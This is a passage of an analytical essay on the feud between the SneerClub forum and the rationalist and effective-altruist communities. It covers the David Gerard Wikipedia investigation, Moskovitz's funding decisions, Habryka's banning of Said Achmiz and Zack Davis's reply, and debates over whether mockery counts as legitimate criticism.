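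Another user said that one might as well ask chimpanzees why they throw excrement. The experimenter replied that comparing opponents to chimpanzees was not the best way for LessWrong to distinguish itself from SneerClub. The user insisted that the description was accurate, a defense that many people who sneer would also give. A third commenter said the comparison was unfair to chimpanzees, who might at least learn sign language.

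A more careful answer divided SneerClub's members into two groups. Some were committed bullies and not worth talking to. Others had spent time near the bullies, absorbed their account of the rationalists, and would be horrified if they saw the situation clearly, so LessWrong should talk to them as earnestly as to anyone else. This at least allowed for dialogue, but it left out people who had read the rationalists for themselves and come to dislike them. Another user said that SneerClub understood the LessWrong worldview well enough and rejected it. The number of former Slate Star Codex readers on SneerClub supports this view. If it is right, there was little to explain to them in the experiment.

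The evidence that SneerClub had a group of committed bullies was its sidebar, which quoted Yudkowsky. The moderator who defended the quotation as sarcasm also called the LessWrong users "obscenely delusional". The user who had proposed the two groups answered that people who fitted Yudkowsky's description had adopted it as their flag. But people often adopt an insult to mock its author, so the quotation is consistent with both readings. The moderator's manner supports the charge of bullying better than the sidebar does.

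The experiment could not show that dialogue was impossible, because SneerClub's half of it barely took place. SneerClub has answered seriously at other times, as when it replied to the visitor considering a career in AI safety.

### The investigation of David Gerard

In 2024 the writer TracingWoodgrains published a long investigation of one SneerClub participant, David Gerard. Gerard had been a Wikipedia administrator since 2004, was a leading figure at RationalWiki, and posted on several forums devoted to mocking things he disliked, including cryptocurrency and libertarians. He had also written more than 3,000 comments on LessWrong, most of them friendly, before he turned against the site around 2014.

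TracingWoodgrains interviewed dozens of people and went through decades of Wikipedia edits, forum posts and logs. He said he was not neutral, because he had many rationalist friends and had long disliked what Gerard was doing. When he asked Gerard for comment, Gerard replied that he could not see this as a "productive use of my time".

The main charge is that Gerard used his command of Wikipedia's rules to damage people he disliked. According to TracingWoodgrains, he became the most frequent editor of the LessWrong article and steered it towards two subjects. One was Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who failed to help create it. The other was neoreaction. Wikipedia requires a published source for such a connection, and TracingWoodgrains describes how Gerard got one:

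1. Gerard spent months helping his friend Elizabeth Sandifer research, edit and publicise a book on neoreaction.
2. An acquaintance of theirs wrote an essay about the book.
3. Gerard cited the essay in the LessWrong article as a reliable source.

Gerard once added a survey in which fewer than 2% of LessWrong users called themselves neoreactionaries. He later questioned its reliability and deleted it.

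Gerard was also involved in the dispute with the Times. The day after Alexander took down his blog, Gerard became the most active editor of Wikipedia's article on him. He repeatedly restored a reference to an academic paper that carried Alexander's real name. After the Times article came out, Gerard boasted that he had sent its reporter, Cade Metz, "SO MUCH material" and had encouraged him to use the name. Wikipedia's editors then voted to ban Gerard from editing about Alexander.

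The ban is the best support for the investigation, because Wikipedia editors imposed it, not rationalists with a grievance. Without it, a sceptic could raise the Chinese robber objection against TracingWoodgrains as well, since anyone who searches more than 200,000 edits for misconduct will probably find some. The evidence about Wikipedia's article on LessWrong is more open to dispute, but the edits are public and readers can follow the chain of citations themselves. Gerard's influence on LessWrong's reputation is harder to measure. One LessWrong user recalled reading the article as a newcomer and concluding that the site "fixates a weird amount on the basilisk thing".

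The investigation is weaker on Gerard's motives. It presents him as someone who loved the old internet, felt rejected by it, and made LessWrong a scapegoat for everything that had gone wrong online. Several LessWrong users objected to this, even though Gerard was an opponent of their community. One, who had argued with Gerard years earlier and found him baffling, wrote that the article documented his behaviour thoroughly but only asserted its account of his psychology. TracingWoodgrains at first defended telling the facts as a story, then called the criticism good feedback. Another user disliked seeing LessWrong reward a story about good people wronged by a bad outsider.

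A commenter on the EA Forum praised the work but thought it understated the link between LessWrong and neoreaction. TracingWoodgrains had called them distinct groups that did not particularly like each other. The commenter said this no longer seemed true and pointed to Manifest, a 2024 festival about prediction markets at a venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Curtis Yarvin, the blogger who founded neoreaction, had held an afterparty. An attendee's account, *My experience at the recently controversial conference/festival on prediction markets*, describes "race science people" who welcomed anyone who had some social skills and stayed calm about their opinions. It adds that nearly all the guests the attendee considered "vaguely racist" went to Yarvin's party, along with well-known members of the community who were probably just curious.

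The objection is a good one about 2024, but it does much less to justify what Gerard wrote in Wikipedia years earlier, and going to a party out of curiosity is different from agreeing with the host. The investigation also concerns one man, and most of what it describes happened on Wikipedia, so it cannot show that other SneerClub members knew about his editing or helped with it.

### Moskovitz and far-right company

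The most consequential criticism from inside EA came from its largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He gives through the foundation Good Ventures, which relies on the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for recommendations. In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) announced on 14 June that the foundation would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual grants. The announcement did not mention rationalists, but the decision stopped Open Philanthropy from using Good Ventures' money for nearly all rationalist community building.

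Moskovitz explained himself in the comments, mostly to Oliver Habryka of LessWrong. He objected to "decoupling", the rationalist habit of judging an idea separately from its associations and from the other opinions of whoever holds it. He thought this had become a purity test, under which people with very fringe opinions were welcome as long as they held at least one view that was both contrarian and true. Another commenter replied that LessWrong was no edgier than the EA Forum and that Manifest was hardly more a rationalist event than an EA one. Moskovitz answered that rationalists were the ones who "actively" made room for such people, even in spaces where they were guests. He said he could not choose EA's norms, only whether to fund them. He no longer wanted to see somebody he loathed given a platform "only to discover I paid for the platform."

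Moskovitz did not say whom he loathed, and these comments never mention race. Yarrow Bouchard, an EA Forum writer who welcomed the decision, took him to mean the racism of some people at Manifest, but admitted that his comments were oblique. His earlier essay, *Works in Progress*, makes that reading more likely. It argues that moral duties should limit how people pursue utilitarian goals, and a member of awful.systems who read it reported that it also objected to decoupling as an excuse for exploring eugenics. The member dated the essay to February 2024, before Manifest.

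Habryka defended decoupling, which he described as refusing to dismiss someone on one topic because of their opinions on another. He said this was very different from welcoming them into the community, which he considered highly selective. He also warned that funders who avoid ideas that could hurt their social standing will drive away people who value intellectual integrity. But he accepted that alienating Moskovitz was a real loss, and that he had failed to persuade someone thoughtful, who cared about many of the same things, of his idea of integrity. Moskovitz in turn accepted Habryka's report that his decision was having a chilling effect at Open Philanthropy, and said he had not intended it, but neither changed his mind about the main question.

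In October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider some of the abandoned areas, including research on whether digital minds matter morally. The announcement did not mention rationalist community building.

### Thorstad on race and selective quotation

David Thorstad, a philosopher who had worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a research centre close to EA, wrote the most extensive criticism about race. One of his blog posts on "human biodiversity", a label for claims that races differ genetically in traits such as intelligence, was about Alexander and opened with an allegedly leaked private email. A reader on the EA Forum called this unfair and unethical, because the email was unconfirmed, readers did not know its context, and Alexander had often pushed back against human biodiversity claims on his blog.

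Thorstad replied that the email was one of several sources and that he had included enough disclaimers "to make a tax lawyer blush". He had left out documents he could not authenticate to his satisfaction. He had looked for a credible denial of the email and found none, and Alexander had declined his request for comment. He had also credited Alexander with one of the best-known critiques of neoreaction, and argued that a person can oppose the worst forms of racism while holding other troubling views.

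Thorstad answered the charge of selective quotation better than most people in the dispute have. He quoted the email in full, gave a reason for each conclusion he drew from it, and invited corrections. The main weakness is that he treats Alexander's silence as evidence that the email is real. Alexander could easily have denied a fake, but he had already explained in 2019 that he avoided giving details to hostile critics, so his silence is only modest evidence. The reader who complained had a weaker case, since they neither said which of Thorstad's conclusions failed to follow nor linked to any of the pushback they had in mind.

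Another commenter, a long-time reader of Alexander, thought the email was probably genuine and mostly agreed with Thorstad about Alexander's views on race. This lowered the commenter's trust in Alexander's political judgment but not in his writing on antidepressants or the replication crisis. The commenter used decoupling to accept the criticism, whereas Moskovitz had treated decoupling as the source of the problem.

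### Bouchard on insularity

Bouchard accepted a much wider range of SneerClub's complaints, including those about contempt for outsiders, needless jargon, weak reactions to racism and sexual harassment, and a habit of treating clever blog posts as established knowledge. In 2025 Bouchard wrote that EA had felt like a community from about 2015 to 2017 or 2018, but that LessWrong's culture had since "colonized" it.

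The most useful of these posts tests a particular boast, that LessWrong recognised the danger of covid before almost everyone else. Bouchard searched the site for early posts and compared their dates with events elsewhere:

| Date in 2020 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 February | The New York Times reports that experts think a pandemic is increasingly likely |
| 25 February | San Francisco declares an emergency, and US health officials warn of severe disruption |
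| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stockpile food and medicine |
| 28 February | LessWrong's most prominent early warning to prepare appears |

Going by these dates, LessWrong was as early as the authorities or slightly later. The search could not capture private conversations or individual preparations, so some rationalists may still have acted early, but the site's posts are poor evidence for the boast.

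In a later argument, Bouchard accused the community of giving opinions without checking them and of having started several cults. A defender found the tone aggressive and replied that Bouchard should also count the community's successes, such as being early to cryptocurrency and AI. The defender agreed there had been "multiple adjacent cults" and said they had acknowledged this before. On racism, the defender asked for Bouchard's strongest example and declined to argue against two of Thorstad's blog posts. Bouchard answered that the evidence was there for anyone who was curious. Another commenter thought that belief in genetic differences in average IQ between black and white people was quite common among rationalists, but that most rationalists did not seem to be right-wing extremists, though nobody gave figures for either claim.

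Bouchard cited personal experience, news reports and Thorstad, and did not credit SneerClub. Bouchard's criticisms overlap heavily with SneerClub's, but anyone who had spent ten years around EA could have reached them independently.

### Did sneering influence the funders?

Some SneerClub members thought they had helped cause Moskovitz's withdrawal. Gerard had found a statement by a LessWrong staff member that Open Philanthropy was avoiding grants with "unacceptable reputational costs" for Moskovitz. A member of awful.systems quoted it and urged the others to keep whistleblowing and sneering, saying that it was working.

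For that to be true, concern about reputation must have driven the decision, and SneerClub must have helped create that concern. The evidence on the first point is mixed. When Habryka guessed that Moskovitz was worried about his public image and about causes that were generally "weird", Moskovitz first called the guess basically right, adding that the harm fell on the whole movement. He then withdrew the comment because he thought readers had misunderstood it. He later wrote that others had framed the debate as being about reputation, while he cared about what he himself was responsible for. Another awful.systems member pointed out to the forum that Moskovitz had described his concerns as moral.

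The second point has less support. Moskovitz explained his decision by citing a recent EA Forum post and his repeated disagreements with what grantees had done. He did not mention SneerClub. When he wrote of reducing his "attack surface", he said he meant attacks from effective altruists.

SneerClub could have influenced the donor indirectly, through the press. Gerard boasted of supplying material to the Times, and TracingWoodgrains reports that he also boasted of providing background for a critical Guardian article about a conference TracingWoodgrains had attended. Such articles could well have made rationalist projects less attractive to a donor, but nobody has shown that they changed this one's mind. Even if they did, the credit would belong mainly to Gerard's work with journalists rather than to the mockery on the forum.

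## Can mockery be legitimate criticism? The argument up to 2026

SneerClub's targets disagreed about whether mockery is a fair way to criticise someone. Alexander ruled out insults in 2014, while Eli Schiff defended sneering in 2017 by comparing it to satire. The argument became more detailed in 2025, when LessWrong's moderators had to decide what to do about a harsh critic among the site's own users.

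### What counts as sneering

LessWrong users disagreed about what "sneering" means. One definition offered there was mocking or deriding something to make other people think less of it. If the sneer works, the community dismisses its target. Some people seem to use the word for any wholesale dismissal, whatever its tone. Mockery and dismissal don't always go together, since a reader can calmly call an essay worthless, or can make fun of one while carefully explaining its main error.

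Wei Dai, a long-standing LessWrong user, doubted that a critic could make a strong criticism without causing offence. Dai thinks offence is about status, and that strong criticism lowers an author's standing however politely it is written, because it implies that the author has published something seriously flawed. Dai asked whether anyone could rewrite a disputed comment to keep its force without offending its target, and expected that nobody could. A moderator agreed that many of the site's best comments lower somebody's status.

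If Dai is right, a forum that wants strong criticism cannot forbid everything that makes an author look worse. Its rules can still distinguish between pointing out an error and only making the author look ridiculous. Unlike ridicule alone, pointing out an error gives readers a reason to think less of the work, which they can check and the author can answer.

A member of LessWrong's team named two cases in which sneering might be acceptable. In the first, an author posts meaningless AI-generated text, a user explains what is wrong with it, and the author replies with more of the same. In the second, an organisation's account keeps posting marketing statements after someone has explained why they do not belong in an intellectual discussion. The team member still thought a plain refusal or a ban would usually be better. In both cases explanation has already failed, and some SneerClub members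 who had given up on the Culture War thread could say that explanation had failed there too.

### Habryka's two attractors

In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (22 August 2025), Habryka proposed a theory of why online communities sneer. He uses "attractor" to mean a condition that communities tend to slide into. His examples of the "sneer attractor" are SneerClub, RationalWiki, the message board 4chan and many parts of Reddit.

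He thinks two things produce it. The first is vagueness. Sneerers avoid saying what their complaint is, so each reader supplies one. Suppose somebody posts a rationalist's essay with the comment "they never learn". One reader upvotes it because the essay's statistics are wrong, and another because its author seems racist. The score looks like agreement, although the two readers object to different things. If anyone asks what the comment meant, the sneerer can say it was ironic.

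The second is that sneerers are not building anything together, only meeting to enjoy looking down on someone. They therefore don't need to communicate precisely, unlike people who trade or work together, who lose something when they misunderstand each other.

Habryka also describes the opposite failure, the "LinkedIn attractor", in which people praise their colleagues, expect praise in return, and frown on public criticism. In one of his examples, the doctors at a hospital refuse to take part in a trial to find out which of them are most effective. Patients would benefit from the results but are too scattered to bargain with the doctors. A group can fall into both failures at once, flattering its own members while sneering at outsiders. Yudkowsky's description of sneer clubs fits this, since he thought their members congratulated each other on every good hit.

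The theory is plausible for a lot of what appears on SneerClub, but Habryka presents it as his "sense" of the culture and illustrates it with a single SneerClub comment. It also has clear exceptions. The critics of the Culture War thread said exactly what was wrong with it and pointed to the upvotes. One awful.systems member went through the tax filings of Lightcone, which Habryka runs, to find out whether it or a related charity owned its conference venue. Members there also corrected each other about Moskovitz's motives. These people made specific claims and checked them together, which Habryka's account leaves out. His theory is more useful for judging single comments than whole forums, because anyone can ask a critic what the problem is and see whether they answer.

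### The case for banning Said Achmiz

Said Achmiz, the critic Habryka banned, was a prolific LessWrong commenter and not a SneerClub member. He had built GreaterWrong, an alternative way to read the site. Habryka estimated that he had spent about a hundred hours in almost every one of the previous seven years trying to change how Achmiz commented before banning him for three years. He feared that Achmiz was pulling LessWrong towards the sneer attractor. But he rated even a comment he chose to show Achmiz at his worst above SneerClub's comments, and he acknowledged that Achmiz had explained it when asked.

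Habryka complained that Achmiz would ask a short question that seemed to imply an author had done something wrong, then call the author's long answer inadequate. When others asked what standard he was applying, Achmiz denied passing judgement on anyone. Habryka guessed that answering a critical comment well takes about five times as long as writing it, so a critic with one free hour a day could use up five hours of other people's time, however good the authors' posts were. He thought ignoring the questions did not solve this, because readers might take silence to mean the author had no answer.

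He then argued that moderators should punish disguised aggression more heavily than open aggression because they catch it less often. He borrowed this reasoning from the economics of crime. If an offender gains *G* from an offence and is caught with probability *p*, a penalty *F* deters the offence only if the expected penalty, *pF*, is greater than *G*. *F* must therefore be greater than *G*/*p*.

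In an invented example, a disguised insult is worth 10 points to the person who makes it, and moderators catch one in five. The penalty must then be more than 50 points to deter these insults. If moderators caught every open insult, a penalty just above 10 would be enough to deter those. Habryka was not claiming that disguised aggression does more harm than open aggression.

The calculation assumes that moderators never punish the innocent. That is a reasonable simplification for burglary, but a disguised insult and an honest question can use the same words. If moderators mistook one honest question in twenty for an insult, a 50-point penalty would take an average of 2.5 points per question from honest questioners, and some would stop asking. Habryka's safeguard is to hold commenters responsible for an unintended meaning only when a substantial share of readers keep finding it. He admits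 that this can fail, because whole groups, including rationalists, sometimes pretend to misunderstand.

### Davis's reply

Zack M. Davis, a frequent LessWrong author and a friend of Achmiz, answered on 30 May 2026 with *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (Davis, 2026), a post of about 18,000 words. He argues that a forum must first ask whether a criticism is correct. He points out that the complaints Habryka reports about LessWrong's commenters are that they are picky, superior and unrewarding, not that they are wrong.

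One of his examples is a dispute about yeast. The writer Benjamin Hoffman had published an explanation of yeast that he thought would enable a reader to make hard cider from apples. Achmiz disagreed and cited instructions warning that naive methods give poor results. Habryka used the exchange to show Achmiz dismissing an author's answers. Davis replies that Habryka never considered whether the answers deserved to be dismissed. Habryka had also described such comments as implying that an author deserved punishment, and Davis responds, "Arguing is not a punishment!"

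The same dispute also contains some support for Habryka. Achmiz's opening comment set two quotations from Hoffman side by side and added only "Hm." Achmiz explained the comment at the time, and Davis can explain it too, but Hoffman first had to work out what he was supposed to have done wrong. Still, Achmiz was willing to explain himself, which is an important difference from the sneerers in Habryka's theory, who never say what their problem is. Davis makes this point in a footnote and finds little resemblance between Achmiz and those sneerers beyond the harshness.

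Davis argues more broadly that a forum cannot force people to improve their arguments without the discomfort of being corrected. He notes that Yudkowsky, in his early essays, told readers to imagine what a sceptic would say and to "think the thought that hurts the most". Davis considers the difference in effort irrelevant because an author who cares about the truth should welcome a good question, even one that takes a long time to answer, and can downvote a bad one and move on.

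This is less convincing because reading bad questions also takes time, as several people who replied to Davis said. One reader of his post separated two kinds of nitpicking. If a mathematician starts a sum at 0 when it should start at 1, a commenter who points this out is being helpful, even if the proof survives. If someone talks about filling the car with petrol, a commenter who objects that petrol goes only in the tank is just being annoying. SneerClub's targets have often accused it of the second kind, which replaces what a writer meant with something sillier. Davis suspected that many people who complain of deliberate misreading simply dislike criticism. Both happen, and readers can only tell whether a complaint is fair by looking at the particular comment.

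Davis also checked some of Habryka's evidence. Habryka had written that many top authors gave Achmiz as a major reason for staying away from the site, and had elsewhere included Alexander among the authors Achmiz discouraged. When Davis asked, Alexander said he had "no direct opinion" of Achmiz and could not remember any personal experience with him. Habryka answered that he and Alexander had discussed Achmiz in about 2019, and Alexander said he basically trusted Habryka's memory. Davis found several authors who disliked Achmiz's comments, including one who felt "a strong sense of sneer", but only one clear case of a prominent author withholding a post because of him. Habryka said the ban did not depend on these complaints.

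Davis's most effective argument was about disguised aggression. Habryka had said that he could handle disdain better if people expressed it openly. But when Davis openly accused the moderators of pandering to "pathetic cry-bullying", Habryka warned him that such remarks would get him banned on other threads. Davis concluded that the moderators' real concern was whom a critic treats with contempt. One warning is not enough to prove that, and Habryka left the comment up. The warning does show how little room a critic had, since moderators might punish contempt whether it was implied in a polite question or stated rudely.

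Readers of Davis's post were divided. One wrote that LessWrong had become less useful in the past year and that Achmiz had been far above average at making specific criticisms. Another rarely took part any more in a different community where Achmiz was active, and compared him at his worst to a SneerClub that was on your side.

### The argument from lost donations

A defender of effective altruism raised a different objection on the EA Forum, in a list of 42 numbered claims about the movement. Donating $50,000 a year to the charities recommended by GiveWell, an organisation that researches which charities do the most good, prevents about ten deaths a year, or one for every $5,000. The writer concluded that anyone who talks a person out of giving that much is causally responsible for about ten deaths a year, and accused most public critics of EA of recklessly ignoring this harm.

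The writer made an exception for critics who had good reason to believe the donations would do more harm than good, and said EA's own principles would then support the criticism. The writer also said people were free to call effective altruists annoying, as long as they did not let children die of malaria because of that annoyance.

The argument assumes that the donor was going to give the money, that the criticism changed the decision, and that the money would not go to something equally good instead. The expected harm can be large even if the first two assumptions are uncertain. If a joke had a 1% chance of putting off such a donor, it would cause 0.1 expected deaths a year.

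The premise about where the money would have gone causes more trouble when the critic is SneerClub. If its jokes put off a donor who had been planning to fund AI safety research, and that donor gives to GiveWell's charities instead, then by the same arithmetic, the mockery saves lives. One critic of EA who answered the list point by point accepted the claim about lost donations, but raised the case of a donor persuaded to switch from GiveWell to AI risk. That switch also leads to about ten more deaths a year, unless the AI work does at least as much good.

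The argument also applies to polite criticism. A courteous article that persuades ten donors to stop giving does far more damage than a sneer that persuades nobody. Mockery is at a disadvantage only under the exception for critics who have good grounds for discouraging a donation, because a critic who gives no reasons has not shown any such grounds.

### Dismissal as self-defence

The best case for a dismissive attitude came from the journalist Max Read in January 2025. In *The Zizians and the Rationalist Death Cults*, he tried to explain why the rationalist community had produced several cult-like groups, the most notorious being the Zizians, followers of a blogger called Ziz. Read quoted LessWrong's description of the people who would fit in there, including those "not afraid to reach weird conclusions if the arguments seem valid". He thought each quality on the list was good by itself,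 but that together they described someone a clever speaker could persuade of anything.

Read thinks rationalists feel they must answer a strange argument point by point before rejecting it. Most other people can say "that sounds nuts" and walk away, an ability he considers important for avoiding cults. A recruiter with endless patience will eventually produce an argument that the listener cannot answer on the spot, and a listener who accepts whatever they cannot refute will then join.

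Some rationalists accept parts of this. In 2025 Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, written by a member of the community, counted perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs and connected the Zizians with six violent deaths. In Slate Star Codex's *Against Interminable Arguments* (2016), Alexander praised the norm that people should defend their beliefs with evidence, but warned that it could lead a community to admire people for reviving endless arguments and treat anyone who avoided them as a coward.

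Read's argument justifies less than it may seem to, because someone who walks away from a recruiter protects themselves but does not show anyone else that the recruiter is wrong. People who trust their gut reactions will also reject true ideas that sound strange, and ten years ago they would have rejected many accurate predictions about AI. Read himself gave reasons for his conclusion, in a newsletter of about 4,700 words, rather than relying on a gut reaction. The newsletter also contains a few plain insults, such as calling rationalists "wall-eyed", but its argument would be complete without them.

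### Gyges on AI safety, and Alexander on Pinker

The dispute reached a larger audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 16 September the software engineer Ian Duncan published *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (2026), a long critical history of the rationalists. He argued that their past mattered because people from the community were now asking the public to trust them on AI. The same day a writer called SE Gyges made a similar case with much more derision on the social network Bluesky, in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult* (2026), and said that such people should not make policy.

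Gyges also argued that debating them "barely matters" because they did not hold their beliefs mainly for rational or empirical reasons. But even if Gyges is right about why people fear AI, their fears could still be justified. Yudkowsky had made the same mistake in his comment on sneer clubs when he explained his critics by their personalities.

The newsletter version followed on 23 October. Its opening makes several claims that readers can check, and Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, reproduces some of the evidence:

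| Claim | Evidence given | How well it holds up |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky helped bring about OpenAI | A 2023 post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, calling him "critical in the decision" to start it | Strong evidence of influence, from someone in a position to know |
| Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, met these ideas early | Two conferences in 2015 that both he and Yudkowsky attended | Shows an opportunity, but not what persuaded him |
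| Yudkowsky would risk nuclear war to stop AI research anywhere | His 2023 essay in *Time* | Right about the nuclear risk, but the quoted passage concerns "large AI training runs", not all research |
| The field is mostly a sex cult | A jibe by roon, an OpenAI employee who posts under that name | Does not support a claim about the whole field |

Gyges had become more careful about one of these points. In the September thread, Gyges called it unlikely that the first conference had led to OpenAI, but in the October article also considered the second conference and concluded that Yudkowsky and EA probably did play a critical role. So a writer who sees little use in arguing with opponents can still take evidence seriously.

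The evidence for the title's insult is much weaker. Roon said that Yudkowsky and his allies were deep in a "sex cult", but immediately afterwards called Yudkowsky a good man and one of the century's most powerful philosophers. The title also uses the word "mostly", and one employee's joke cannot establish what most people in a field are like. The documented claims show that Yudkowsky has greatly influenced the AI industry, which is a good reason to examine his ideas closely, but they do not show that his ideas are wrong.

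Direct replies to Gyges from prominent rationalists are hard to find. But a few weeks earlier, Alexander had himself derided the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is so dangerous. Pinker had declined Alexander's challenge to a public debate in an open letter with four arguments. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) wrote that he had proposed a debate only because duels are illegal, and that he would have enjoyed watching Pinker "squirm" on stage. He promised to answer the arguments first and impugn Pinker's honour afterwards.

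Alexander began with Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing. He replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, whatever the right definition, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human ability. He then went through Pinker's doubts about earlier models. In 2022 they had disagreed about whether larger models would stop failing at simple sums, such as adding one trophy to two. Pinker guessed they would keep failing, but GPT-4 later did such sums easily.

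If sneering is mockery meant to lower someone in other people's eyes, parts of this letter are sneering, and they are hard to reconcile with Alexander's own rule against insults. But he quoted Pinker's arguments and gave the dates of his predictions, so Pinker could answer them one at a time, and a reader who dislikes the jokes can still check who was right about the trophies.
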